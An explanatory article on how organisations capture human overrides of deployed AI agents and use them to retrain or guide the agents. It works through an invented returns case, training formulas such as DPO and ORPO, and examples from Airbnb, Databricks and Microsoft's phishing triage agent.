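# Learning from human overrides: how corrections to deployed AI agents are captured and used to change their behaviour

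## What an override is and how an agent can learn from it

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or changing a file. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, which companies connect to tools such as a payments system or a code editor. People who check an agent's work sometimes replace, undo or block its decisions, and an organisation can store these overrides and use them to change how the agent behaves afterwards. Companies and researchers have built systems that do this for customer support, office work, code review, programming and robotics. There is also evidence from hospitals and courts on how often people are right when they overrule software.

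There is no generally agreed definition of "agent". *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of deployed systems, uses a loose combination of properties: the system can reach a goal without exact instructions, its actions affect the world with little human mediation, and it behaves as if it were pursuing an objective. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), uses a stricter definition: a system must be able to do most of a task independently while still relying on a person for critical decisions, which is where overrides happen. In practice, the system must be able to write to a computer and choose its own tools.

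### Overrides, edits, rejections and implied corrections

An override is a person's decision to replace, reverse or block what an AI system has decided or proposed. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". An override is one kind of correction, which is any human feedback that marks an agent's output as wrong or unwanted. The reviewer is the person who checks the agent's work and may correct it.

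An edit changes part of the output and keeps the rest. A rejection turns the output down, with or without a replacement. A reviewer might edit a draft refund letter to soften its tone or to refuse the refund, but only the second change overrides the agent's decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a company's draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, proposes an optional flag to distinguish these cases. They argue that if reviewers mostly refine the wording, the problem is how the agent expresses its decisions, whereas if they mostly substitute a different decision, the problem is the agent's judgement, which needs a different fix.

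Many corrections are only implied, as when a programmer deletes the agent's code or a customer types the same request again. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and found that only 59.4% of the code the agents produced survived into the versions that developers saved. Most of the loss was code that people chose not to keep. In the sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users also pushed back in words after roughly 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These developers had opted in to having their sessions logged, so they may not be typical. A deletion is also weak evidence of a correction, because the developer may have dropped the feature.

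Chat users leave similar traces. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts negative feedback into rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without the fix, pointing it out with the fix, and asking for missing information. The paper's automatic detector, built on the small and now old model GPT-4o-mini, found only about 36% of the feedback that human readers had marked in full conversations. Praise can also mislead, since some of it went to models that had complied with harmful requests. *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also suggests watching for retries, abandoned tasks and escalations, though none of these signals comes with an explanation.

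### A cracked lamp and its correction record

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle returns. A customer writes, "The lamp has a crack in the base and I don't want it any more. How do I send it back?" The agent treats this as a change of mind, so under the shop's policy the customer must pay the postage and wait for the refund until the lamp is back. A reviewer reverses the decision, refunds the customer at once, sends a free return label and writes down her reason. The policy also requires a photograph of the damage before any refund, but she skips this step, as she always does for cheap items, and doesn't mention it in her reason.

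The shop stores all this as a correction record:

| Field | Entry for the lamp | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The customer's message; a $45 lamp, delivered nine days earlier | Judging whether a later case is similar |
| Agent's output | Change of mind; customer pays $8 postage; refund on receipt | Keeping the mistake available for study or training |
| Human's replacement | Damaged item; free label; full refund now; no photograph | Supplying a better answer, in the reviewer's view |
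| Kind of change | Different decision | Separating this from a change of wording |
| Reason, from a list | Wrong policy applied | Counting similar mistakes |
| Reason, free text | "Arrived damaged, not a change of mind. Customer shouldn't pay postage." | Showing which lesson the reviewer had in mind |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 14 | Finding out whether a practice belongs to one person |
| Policy reference | Returns policy, damaged goods | Comparing the override with the written rules |
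| Software version | Returns agent 3.2 | Telling old faults from current ones |
| Time | 6 October, 10:42 | Placing the decision among changes of policy |

Published designs come close to this list. Shahid and colleagues give a sample record for a damaged order, in which a reviewer makes the tone warmer for a customer of eight years and mentions a goodwill credit. The record holds a fingerprint of the agent's draft, each change, the final text, the reviewer, the rationale, short tags, policy references and the time. Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback*, a training module about a fictional retailer, describes a record with the customer's request, the proposed action, the correct action, the category of mistake, the approver and a link to the log of the agent's actions. AWS warns that without the version field, a team cannot tell which change to the agent made things better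 or worse.

The reason for an override is the field most likely to be empty. *Potato*, a tool people use to correct logs of an agent's steps, has its reason box turned off by default, according to its *Trajectory Correction → SFT/DPO Training Data*. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined 654 rejected pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) from five coding agents and from human developers. Of these, 67.9% had no clear feedback from the reviewer.

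### Five uses of one record

The shop can use the lamp record in at least five ways, which differ in how much of the record they keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders training methods similarly, from those that preserve a whole written critique to those that reduce it to a single number.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. In each example, the customer's message and the order details are the input x, and the reviewer's handling is the target y. Training minimises −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x, so the reviewer's handling becomes more likely. The example leaves out the agent's mistake and often the reason for the correction, although *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes later methods that keep the critique in the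 training input so that the model can learn how a comment leads to a revision.

Customers see no change until the shop has pooled the record with others, trained a new model and released it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) notes that this approach needs training infrastructure, risks "catastrophic forgetting" (new training damages older abilities), and requires new evaluation and safety work for every update. Undoing the lesson is just as awkward, because the shop has no entry to delete. It must either return to an earlier model, losing whatever else the newer one has learned, or train again without the record.

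A preference pair keeps the mistake. It consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked better than the other: here, the reviewer's handling and the agent's. Potato writes each correction to one file as a fine-tuning example and to another as a preference pair, so the choice costs the shop almost nothing at the recording stage. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, set out the formula behind a common training method, direct preference optimisation. For one pair, and without the usual scaling constant, training minimises

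−log σ( log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where y⁺ is the reviewer's version, y⁻ is the agent's, π₀ is the model before training, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value falls as the model comes to favour the reviewer's version over the agent's more strongly than it did at the start. Training acts on every difference between the two versions, so the skipped photograph gets a push along with the free postage.

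Preference pairs change the model's weights, and are as slow to take effect and as hard to undo as fine-tuning examples. Training a separate small set of add-on weights for each piece of feedback may partly solve this. Stephan and colleagues did so and then added two sets together, in ten pairings. The model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as it had followed each alone. An organisation might therefore be able to withdraw a lesson by leaving out its set, but the experiment tested only adding sets together.

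Developers also train a model on preference pairs before they release it. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a hired annotator (or another model) marks the better one. If both answers charge the customer for postage, neither choice teaches the model that the shop should pay. An override, by contrast, comes from someone handling a real case. That person can supply an answer the model never produced, and may know an organisational preference, a way of working that a general-purpose model could not know. However, overrides have narrower coverage because they come only from cases that somebody checked.

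The shop can also store the correction as feedback without changing the model's weights. When a message about a cracked vase arrives, the software searches the stored feedback, finds the lamp record and adds it to the model's input. The correction can take effect from the next conversation, and deleting the record undoes it. This depends on the search finding the right record and the model following it. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company behind the memory system they tested, ran an agent four times through each of 97 simulated banking tasks. After each run, the agent could write a lesson of the form "when this happens, do that" into a searchable store. When the agent was told only whether it was right or wrong, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without the store. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, its success rate was 2.6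 times as high as without the store. This is decent evidence that an agent learns more from a replacement than from a bare rejection. But the agent repeated the same tasks and always received correct feedback, neither of which the shop can count on.

A learned rule is a written instruction derived from one or more corrections, and it can come with an automatic check. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns such rules for coding agents. The system extracts the wanted behaviour, scope, conditions and exceptions from a correction and reconciles them with its existing rules. It then tries to build a check, either as an ordinary program or, if the rule needs interpretation, as a prompt for a language model. Before switching the check on, it tests it on invented cases that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A clear rule without a reliable check still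 serves as guidance, but an ambiguous rule stays inactive.

For the lamp, the rule might be "If an item arrived damaged, do not charge return postage." A simple program could hold back any reply that labels a return as damaged and still quotes a postage fee. But it would have missed the original mistake, because the agent never labelled the lamp as damaged. To catch that mistake, the checker has to read the customer's message. The rule takes effect as soon as the system has processed it, typically within later turns, and the shop can rewrite or withdraw it in plain language.

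The crudest use is a negative reward. A reward is a number used in training to score an outcome, and the shop might give the agent's handling of the lamp −1. Training on rewards makes outputs with good feedback more likely and outputs with bad feedback less likely (*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, 2025). The number includes neither the replacement nor the reason, so it doesn't show whether the fault lay in the classification, the postage or the tone. If the reward changes the weights, the shop again has to wait for a training run, and again needs an earlier model or a new run to undo the change.

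Rewards are attractive because they are easy to collect. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that computes a reward between −1 and 1 from the user's next message, using words that express sentiment and a measure of whether the topic continues. The system uses this reward to adjust a stored profile of the user without changing the model's weights, so the effect occurs during use and an operator could reset it.

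### Scope and error

A correction's scope is the set of future cases it should affect, and none of these uses determines the scope of the lamp override. The reviewer could have meant that the shop should pay postage on all returns, on returns of damaged items, or only for this customer, whom the reviewer may have recognised. The agent might learn too narrow a lesson and charge postage to the next customer with a cracked vase, or too wide a lesson and have the shop pay for everyone who dislikes the colour.

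Stephan and colleagues measured the second kind of failure in 2024. They took 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in some contexts and tested them on prompts inside the scope, unrelated prompts, and near misses that resembled the feedback but fell outside its scope. (A near miss for the shop would be a customer returning a table with a "distressed" finish because it doesn't suit the room.) When they put the feedback into the model's input, with an instruction to apply it only where relevant, the model scored 0.68 out of 1 for following it inside the scope, but its behaviour outside the scope also shifted by 0.50. Their own training method, which adds examples of behaviour that should stay the same, reduced that shift to 0.15 but also lowered the score inside the scope to 0.56. The model was small and is now old, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact figures.

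A reason narrows the possible explanations for an override. If the reviewer writes "Arrived damaged, not a change of mind", it is unlikely that the shop should pay for all returns or that the reviewer was doing one customer a favour. It is still unclear whether a crushed box around an intact lamp counts as damage, and what to do about a lamp that breaks a week after delivery.

The reviewer may also be wrong. The customer never wrote that the lamp *arrived* cracked; the reviewer assumed this and recorded it as fact. The lamp had been in the house for up to nine days and could have fallen off a shelf. Skipping the photograph may be sensible for a $45 lamp, but it is the reviewer's habit, not company policy, and an agent trained on her version would learn the habit along with the postage rule.

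Comparing reviewers is a better way to separate habit from knowledge than counting how often a correction recurs, since people repeat both. If one reviewer in twenty skips the photograph, that is a habit, but if all twenty skip it, the written policy may be out of date. Shahid and colleagues caution against automatically treating override records as ground truth, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased, rushed or bound by local practice. The harm from a bad correction also depends on how widely it is applied. Applied to one customer, the reviewer's shortcut costs the shop at most one unjustified refund, but applied to all damaged items, it removes the evidence from every claim. Microsoft suggests using only rejections with a specific category or a detailed comment as test cases for the next version of the agent, but the lamp record would easily pass that filter.

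## Airbnb: support staff's choices and written reasons retrain the model

Airbnb has retrained a customer-support model on feedback that its support staff gave while serving customers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a pilot of it. The software only suggests replies, and staff decide what the customer receives, so it acts less independently than the returns agent that misjudged the cracked lamp. The paper was peer-reviewed, but all eleven authors worked for Airbnb and were reporting on their own product.

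Three models work in sequence to produce a suggestion. A retrieval model searches about ten thousand documents, including help articles, internal policies and past cases, and picks out the 75 passages closest to the customer's message. A ranking model scores these and keeps the best eight. A generation model then reads the conversation and the eight passages and writes a reply that cites its sources. When the reply is bad, the retrieval model may have missed the right policy, the ranking model may have dropped it, or the generation model may have misread it. A thumbs-down wouldn't show which model failed, so Airbnb asks its staff for four separate judgements.

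### Four judgements on each case

The staff member first compares two suggested replies, shown in random order, and marks one as slightly better, better or significantly better. Next, they record whether they used a suggestion and explain why in free text. They then rate the relevance of the documents behind the suggestions. Finally, they identify any information the model was missing, such as a policy it failed to find or an unwritten working practice.

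Suppose a guest's rented flat has no heating. Both suggestions offer a partial refund, and the staff member prefers the friendlier one but uses neither, because the guest is entitled to move to another flat. The preference teaches the generation model about tone. Airbnb needs the staff member's other judgements to learn that the system found the wrong policy. In those, the staff member marks the refund policy as irrelevant and names the rebooking policy as missing.

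The median time for each of the four judgements was between one and two minutes, but a few slow cases pulled the averages up to between 3.4 and 4.6 minutes. The averages add up to almost 16 minutes a case, or nearly three hours a day at about 11 cases per person. Zhao and colleagues also report that these staff stayed about as productive as colleagues who annotated nothing, which is hard to reconcile with three hours of annotation unless the timers kept running while people did other work. Judging by the medians, annotation took closer to an hour a day. That is still a lot to ask of support staff indefinitely, and the paper lists fatigue among its limitations.

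### Checking the annotations before training

Human experts and a language model both compare the annotations with what the staff member actually did. They look for four kinds of conflict:

- The person prefers one reply but sends the other.
- They reject a reply for its formatting and then use the same formatting.
- They act on a policy that they have rated irrelevant.
- They give the customer an important detail, such as a refund amount, without recording that the model lacked it.

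These checks find inconsistency, which is only one sign of a mistake. The reviewer in the lamp example would pass because she wrote that the lamp had arrived damaged and then acted on that belief. The checks miss a wrong belief that a person holds consistently, and any mistake that the whole team shares.

Airbnb had previously collected annotations offline, by giving annotators spreadsheets of past conversations. Live annotation did better on all three judgements that the company could compare. Agreement with the checkers rose from 63.5% to 83.2% for preferences, from 72.1% to 77.5% for the decision to use a reply, and from 43.6% to 92.3% for the relevance of documents. The increase for relevance is plausible, because someone who has just solved a case knows which policy they needed. The increase for preferences is less certain, because agreement was only about 67% in a later experiment with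 the same live tool, about four points above the old method. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the drop from 83.2%.

That later experiment covered about 2,000 cases and tested whether staff could leave the annotation until a conversation had ended. The delay made almost no difference to the first three judgements, but agreement on missing knowledge fell from 76.5% to 63.9%, perhaps because people forget what they had to look up. The drop was more than 18 points when a language model checked the annotations and 6.5 points when human experts did. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing knowledge at once, where customers can wait a little, and leaving the rest until later.

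The paper averages the two checkers' scores because they correlate at above 0.90. However, the eight pairs of averages in its appendix are enough to produce a correlation of 0.90 on their own. The checkers' scores could therefore correlate just because both find relevance ratings more reliable than preferences, even if they don't flag the same cases.

Airbnb then filters the annotations before training. Fixed rules set a minimum score from the checks and a minimum strength of preference, and a language model acting as a judge removes examples that follow the instructions poorly. The judge removed 14.3% of the examples before training of the retrieval and ranking models, and 34.5% before training of the generation model.

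*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about filtering in a related Airbnb system, which drafts case notes for staff to edit. Some edits reflect a personal preference or the needs of a single case, so a language model checks every edit and people check a sample. A stronger model rewrites the edits that fail, and only pairs in which the new version is clearly better go into training. Training on about 8,000 such examples raised the overall quality score from 0.879 to 0.885 on 1,200 randomly sampled cases. The gain is statistically significant but small, and the score came partly from another language model.

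Wu and colleagues also compared their judge with an expert audit of 522 cases. Inaccurate notes were rare, and the published figures imply that only 41% of the notes the judge flagged as inaccurate were actually inaccurate. Ordinary human annotators did worse, at 33%. A filter this imprecise could remove more sound examples than bad ones.

This may not matter much if there is plenty of data. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data and found that models usually turned out better when doubtful pairs were removed than when their labels were swapped. A majority vote among six scoring models was also more reliable than a single judge. When they varied the share of data removed by two of the methods, they found that removing 20% to 30% worked best, a little less than Airbnb removed for its generation model. But Yeh and Li had no correct answers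 to compare with, so they couldn't count the good examples that each method lost. Those losses matter particularly to an organisation whose house rules depart from common practice, because a general-purpose judge could mistake the rules it wants its model to learn for errors.

### Retraining and ORPO

The annotations train all three models. The retrieval model's positive examples are passages that staff rated relevant or helpful, and material that staff supplied themselves. Its negative examples are passages that staff rated irrelevant, and others drawn at random. The ranking model learns from the same ratings to label a passage as relevant or not. The generation model learns from preference pairs, using odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO).

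Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained a small model only on replies that people had preferred, the replies that people had rejected became more likely too, since both kinds resemble each other far more than they resemble random text. ORPO keeps the fine-tuning and adds a penalty. For one pair, training minimises

−log P(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ( log [odds(y⁺ | x) / odds(y⁻ | x)] )

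where odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x)).

Here x is the conversation with its retrieved passages, y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the other one. P is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive piece of a reply, so long replies aren't penalised for their length. The first term rewards the model for imitating the preferred reply. The second, weighted by λ, rewards it for favouring that reply over the other. Hong and colleagues used λ values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. Unlike direct preference optimisation, ORPO doesn't need a copy of the original model for comparison, which saves memory and computation.

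Suppose the model starts with P = 0.5 for the preferred reply and 0.6 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so their ratio is 0.67. Applying σ to the logarithm of a ratio r gives r/(1 + r), which is 0.4 here. With natural logarithms and λ = 0.1, the total is

−log 0.5 − 0.1 × log 0.4 = 0.69 + 0.09 = 0.78

If training moves the preferred reply's probability to 0.6 and the rejected reply's to 0.4, the total falls to 0.55. If the rejected reply instead gains as much as the preferred one and reaches 0.7, the total falls only to 0.60. Most of the fall comes from imitation, which treats the two outcomes as equal, and the penalty makes training favour the first.

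The formula doesn't include the staff member's reason or the strength of the preference, although Airbnb can use the strength beforehand to choose pairs. Zhao and colleagues mention using staff-written material to train the retrieval and ranking models, but they mention only pairwise feedback for the generation model. Airbnb may therefore be training the generation model without its most informative overrides, in which staff reject both suggestions and write their own reply.

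Airbnb trained each model further from its previous version on a mix of old and new examples, in equal parts for the generation model. Compared with training only on new data, mixing raised the precision of document ranking by 8% on historical cases and by 4% on recent ones. The gain on historical cases would be expected if old examples keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier. The gain on recent cases suggests that the new batches were too small or too narrow to train on alone.

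Each update took three months with the offline process and weeks with the live one. That is much faster, but still slow compared with stored feedback.

### The pilot

Forty support staff annotated more than 5,000 cases. They served US customers through a messaging channel where replies could take hours. Airbnb trained on the first 90% of the data and tested on the last 10%. It compared its earlier system with one trained on offline annotations and one trained on live annotations.

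| Measure | Baseline | Offline-trained | Live-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of relevant documents among the 75 retrieved | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision: share of the top 8 that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The citation score measures the overlap between the sources that the model and a person cite for the same case. If the model cites documents a and b and the person cites a, c and d, they share one of four documents, so the score is 0.25. The best system scored only 0.134, so the model and the staff usually cited different documents.

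The reported gains, such as 11.7% in recall and 8.4% in helpfulness, are relative to the baseline. The offline-trained system achieved 40% to 70% of the improvement, depending on the measure. Only the remainder, between 0.014 and 0.038 on each measure, supports the case for live annotation.

Even that remainder is hard to interpret, because the test set came from the same live process as the live-trained system's training data. The same staff judged which documents were relevant, using the same interface in the same period. The gap between 43.6% and 92.3% agreement on relevance suggests that offline annotators applied quite different standards, so that the offline-trained system was trained on one standard and tested on another. Some of the live-trained system's advantage could therefore come from learning how these 40 people label documents. A fairer comparison would use cases labelled by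 experts who took no part in either process.

Training the model to match Airbnb's staff makes some sense, because they know the company's preferences better than outside experts would. But a test built from the staff's own labels can't reveal a mistake that they share, because a model that learned the mistake would score higher. The test cases are later than the training cases, so the scores are reasonable evidence that lessons carry forward in time. They don't show whether the model applies a lesson too widely. To measure that, Airbnb would also need to test cases that resemble the ones a lesson covers but where the lesson doesn't apply.

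Measures other than these scores also suggest a benefit. Human judges preferred the live-trained system's replies in 60.1% of comparisons and the baseline's in 33.3%. Staff adopted the live-trained system's suggestions 4.5% more often than the baseline's. Adoption is the more persuasive measure because it reflects what staff did with real customers, but Zhao and colleagues give neither the baseline adoption rate nor a margin of error. If staff had adopted 40% of the baseline's suggestions, the new rate could be about 42% or 44.5%, depending on whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. Both results compare the live-trained system with the baseline, so they can't show that live annotations work better than offline ones.

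The filter may explain more of the result than the live annotation does. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the same live batches without the language-model judge that filters them, recall fell from 0.708 to 0.670 and the citation score from 0.131 to 0.112. Both scores are identical to the offline-trained system's, as is precision, at 0.394. This might be a coincidence or a copying error, but if the figures are genuine, unfiltered live annotations were no better than offline ones for finding and citing documents. The unfiltered system scored slightly higher than the offline-trained one on helpfulness (0.696 against 0.691), but that gap is smaller than the difference between the filtered system's scores in this experiment (0.703) and the main one (0.713).

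The ranking model did best when it learned only from staff annotations that the checkers had confirmed, but the retrieval model did best when disputed annotations were included too. A few wrong passages probably do little harm among the 75 that the retrieval model returns, whereas the ranking model selects only eight.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on four other models. Helpfulness rose from 0.37 to 0.64 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion. All of these models are now old, and a stronger model would probably gain less in general helpfulness because it starts out more helpful, but it would still have to learn Airbnb's own policies.

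### Preferred replies and well-sourced replies

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the generation model only on pairs in which staff had marked one reply as better or significantly better. Helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. They then kept only pairs in which staff had also adopted the reply. The citation score rose to 0.137, about 11% above its starting value, but helpfulness was 0.718, so requiring adoption removed two thirds of the earlier gain.

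Part of that lost gain may have been an artefact of how helpfulness was measured. Half of the measure comes from a model that Airbnb had trained on human preferences, and the other half from GPT-4's answers to a series of questions. A system trained on preferences will tend to score highly when a model of preferences rates it, whether or not it serves customers better.

Studies of other systems also suggest that preferences are a poor guide to sourcing. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of people's choices between answers from AI search tools, users favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). By contrast, in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), researchers judging 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions leaned towards answers with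 a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. Both effects were small, at 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points for a typical difference between answers. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, judges also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

The two studies disagree about whether people like more citations, perhaps because their judges and tasks were so different. In both, a preference for an answer doesn't reliably show that the sources support it. If Airbnb's staff resemble the researchers, preference training could teach the model to cite less, which would lower its overlap with the staff's own citations. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

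Adoption probably works better because staff are answerable for a reply they send to a customer, which gives them more reason to check the policy behind it than if they were only choosing between two replies. Requiring adoption also changes which cases enter the training data, perhaps leaving mostly simple ones with obvious sources, and this could also explain the improvement. A comparison with an equally large random sample of preferred replies would control for the amount of data, and a sample matched for difficulty would control for how hard the cases are.

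### The written reasons

Airbnb collects a free-text reason with every adoption decision, and Zhao and colleagues say these reasons help improve the generation model. However, no experiment in the paper or its appendices isolates their effect, and the appendix on training describes preferences, relevance ratings and staff-written material but doesn't mention the reasons. The reasons are most clearly useful in the checks, where a stated objection to a reply's formatting can be found to contradict what the person then sent. The pilot is therefore evidence for learning from staff's choices and ratings, but it doesn't show whether their explanations add anything.

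*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained with and without explanations, which Airbnb did not do. The models trained with explanations learned to predict why a reply was preferred as well as which reply was preferred. When two models trained with ORPO were compared directly, the one trained with explanations won 55% of comparisons and the other won 43%. With direct preference optimisation, explanations reduced the data needed to reach the same level from about 9,000 pairs to about 3,000. Models learned faster from general explanations, such as that a reply was clearer or more concise, than from detailed ones, perhaps because the same few points recurred across many examples.

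Bad explanations made the model much worse. When Just and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each belonged to a different pair, the model trained on them won fewer than 1% of comparisons against the one trained on the originals. A model trained on explanations with their meaning reversed won 10%. A language model had written all the explanations, and another language model judged the results. Support staff write in a hurry, and their reasons will sometimes be vague or mistaken, but those reasons may also contain company knowledge that no general-purpose model could supply. Airbnb could find out which effect is stronger by training twice on the same pairs, once with the reasons and once without.

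## Workplace assistants that store corrections and look them up later

Airbnb's models can learn from a choice between two replies even if nobody explains the choice. An assistant that relies on stored feedback depends much more on the explanation, because that is usually what it stores. However, a correction can affect its next task, without weeks of retraining.

### One sentence about PostgreSQL

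Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, describes how this works in *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*. Its chatbot, Knowledge Assistant, answers questions from a company's own documents. In the example, a firm that hosts databases runs the chatbot for its users. Someone asks how to extract part of a date in SQL, a language for querying databases, and the chatbot recommends a function called weekofyear(). The function exists in several versions of SQL, including MySQL, but not in PostgreSQL, which the firm's users prefer. An expert writes that the answer should be compatible with PostgreSQL, and the software stores the comment.

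Later, a user asks how to get the difference between two dates in SQL without mentioning PostgreSQL. The software finds the expert's comment and classifies it as relevant. One component rewrites the search query for PostgreSQL, and another writes a PostgreSQL answer from the documents the search returns.

The comment has to change both the search and the component that writes the answer. MySQL has a function called DATEDIFF for finding the difference between two dates, while in PostgreSQL you subtract one date from the other. If the comment reached only the component that writes the answer, that component might have only MySQL pages to work from. If it reached only the search, the answer could still recommend DATEDIFF by default, even with the right pages available.

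Databricks uses the term "assignment" problem for deciding which component should receive a piece of feedback. Airbnb handles it by asking staff for four judgements on each case. In Knowledge Assistant, the expert writes one comment, and each component receives the feedback relevant to its job and adapts. This is much less work for the expert, but nobody confirms that the feedback reached the right component. If the next answer is still wrong, the expert has to read a log of the chatbot's steps to find out why.

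The other problem is deciding which later questions the comment applies to. It should affect every question about SQL, but not a question about which of two charting tools to use. The charting question is easy to exclude because charts have little to do with databases. A customer's question about how to move data out of MySQL would be harder, because some of the commands in the answer must be MySQL commands. The expert's comment contains no such exception, so the model would have to infer it.

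Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a later design for language models that grade other models' work. It divides feedback between two stores. One contains general guidelines, which the software adds to every input, and the other contains specific examples, which it adds only when they resemble the current case. Removing either store lowered the grader's scores. Adapting to as many as 50 examples took about 40 seconds and cost about $0.03. However, the scope of a comment is largely set when the software turns it into a guideline, because no later search filters out guidelines that are too broad.

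### The test with 32 pieces of feedback

Databricks tested the Knowledge Assistant chatbot on questions about the company's own product documentation, each with a reference answer. The company also had a list of what an expert might expect from the answers. Its researchers used this list to write short comments on a few of the chatbot's answers, then scored the chatbot on new questions.

One language model scored completeness (how well an answer matched the reference answer), and another scored adherence (whether the answer met the expert's expectations). Some improvement was visible after only four pieces of feedback. With 32, adherence rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and completeness rose by 12 percentage points.

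The test questions were new, so the result is evidence that the feedback carried over to other cases. But the comments and the scoring both came from the same list of expectations, so the test measured whether the chatbot follows preferences once someone has told it what they are. The competing systems had received no feedback and also scored low on adherence. A fairer comparison would be with a chatbot that receives all 32 comments with every question, since the comments are short and easily fit into a model's input. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether searching for relevant feedback helped.

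The rise in completeness is weak evidence that the software didn't often apply comments to the wrong questions, since that would probably have moved the answers further from the reference answers. But Databricks gives no separate score for near misses, and a prepared list of expectations doesn't include the disagreements and mistakes of real experts.

The language-model judges are another weakness. Databricks gives examples of judges disagreeing with experts. In one, the judge approves a support bot's correct explanation of two charges on a frustrated customer's account, but the expert finds the reply too cold. In another, the judge passes a database query that the expert rejects, partly because it counts cancelled orders. In a separate project, Databricks also found that its judge was "too 'polite'". A lenient judge would probably have raised the scores both before and after the feedback,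 so leniency alone is unlikely to explain a jump of almost 70 points, though the final figure of nearly 80% is less certain.

Databricks' later *Memory scaling for AI agents* compares the MemAlign design with a stronger baseline, an agent given instructions written by experts. Researchers used MemAlign with Genie, a tool that answers business questions by writing database queries. As they added annotated examples, Genie's score on new questions rose from near zero to 70%, about 5% better than the agent with expert instructions. In another test, they used records of past conversations that a language model had filtered for helpfulness. After 62 records, the score had risen from 2.5% to over 50%, compared with 33.0% for the expert instructions.

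These results suggest that stored experience can compete with a carefully written manual. Most of what the researchers stored was examples and ordinary conversations, so the results aren't evidence about corrections in particular. Databricks compared written feedback with labels alone in one small experiment on a grader. Feedback had a slight advantage when there were five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as more accumulated. If the same is true of agents, asking people to explain their corrections is most worthwhile when there are few of them.

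### An analyst changes a phishing verdict

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, originally called the Phishing Triage Agent, handles emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (messages designed to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files). The agent closes the alert if it decides that the email is harmless, and leaves the case open for a security analyst if it decides that the email is malicious. Microsoft has extended the agent to some alerts about cloud services and user accounts, but analysts can teach it only about email and collaboration alerts.

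An analyst who disagrees with the agent's verdict on an email changes it and explains why in a text box. By default, the explanation goes into an audit record and doesn't affect the agent. If the analyst selects "Use this feedback to teach the agent", the agent turns the explanation into a lesson, which the analyst can preview before saving. The software also checks whether the feedback is relevant to the email and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. When a similar email arrives, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence, but the lesson alone doesn't decide the verdict.

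Separating the override from the lesson lets an analyst handle an exception without making it a general rule. Suppose a director on holiday sends a genuine but odd-looking request from a private address. The analyst can mark it as harmless without teaching the agent that requests from private addresses are safe.

Microsoft also advises analysts to make their feedback specific. It recommends naming the one approved provider of file-sharing emails, because "our authorized providers" gives the agent nothing to check. "This email should be treated as phishing" is worse because it gives no reason. But a specific lesson can still be too broad. One of Microsoft's recommended examples treats any email as phishing if its subject line requests a billing transaction. That might suit a company that handles every bill through a separate portal, but elsewhere it would flag genuine invoices. The automatic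 checks look for irrelevance and conflict, so the analyst has to notice when a lesson is too broad.

Anyone with at least the same permissions as the agent can teach it. For email, that means permission to read reported messages and manage alerts, which most analysts on the team probably have. Only someone with the more powerful Security Administrator role can reject a lesson afterwards.

Every piece of feedback appears on a management page, whether or not the analyst used it for teaching. The page shows the original verdict, the changed verdict, the analyst's words, the lesson, the analyst's name, the date and the status. This is close to the correction record for the cracked lamp, although the fields Microsoft lists don't include the agent's software version. When an administrator rejects a lesson, the agent stops using it, but the entry remains for auditing. Administrators have to reject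 lessons one at a time. Removing the agent deletes all the feedback but keeps the history of past cases.

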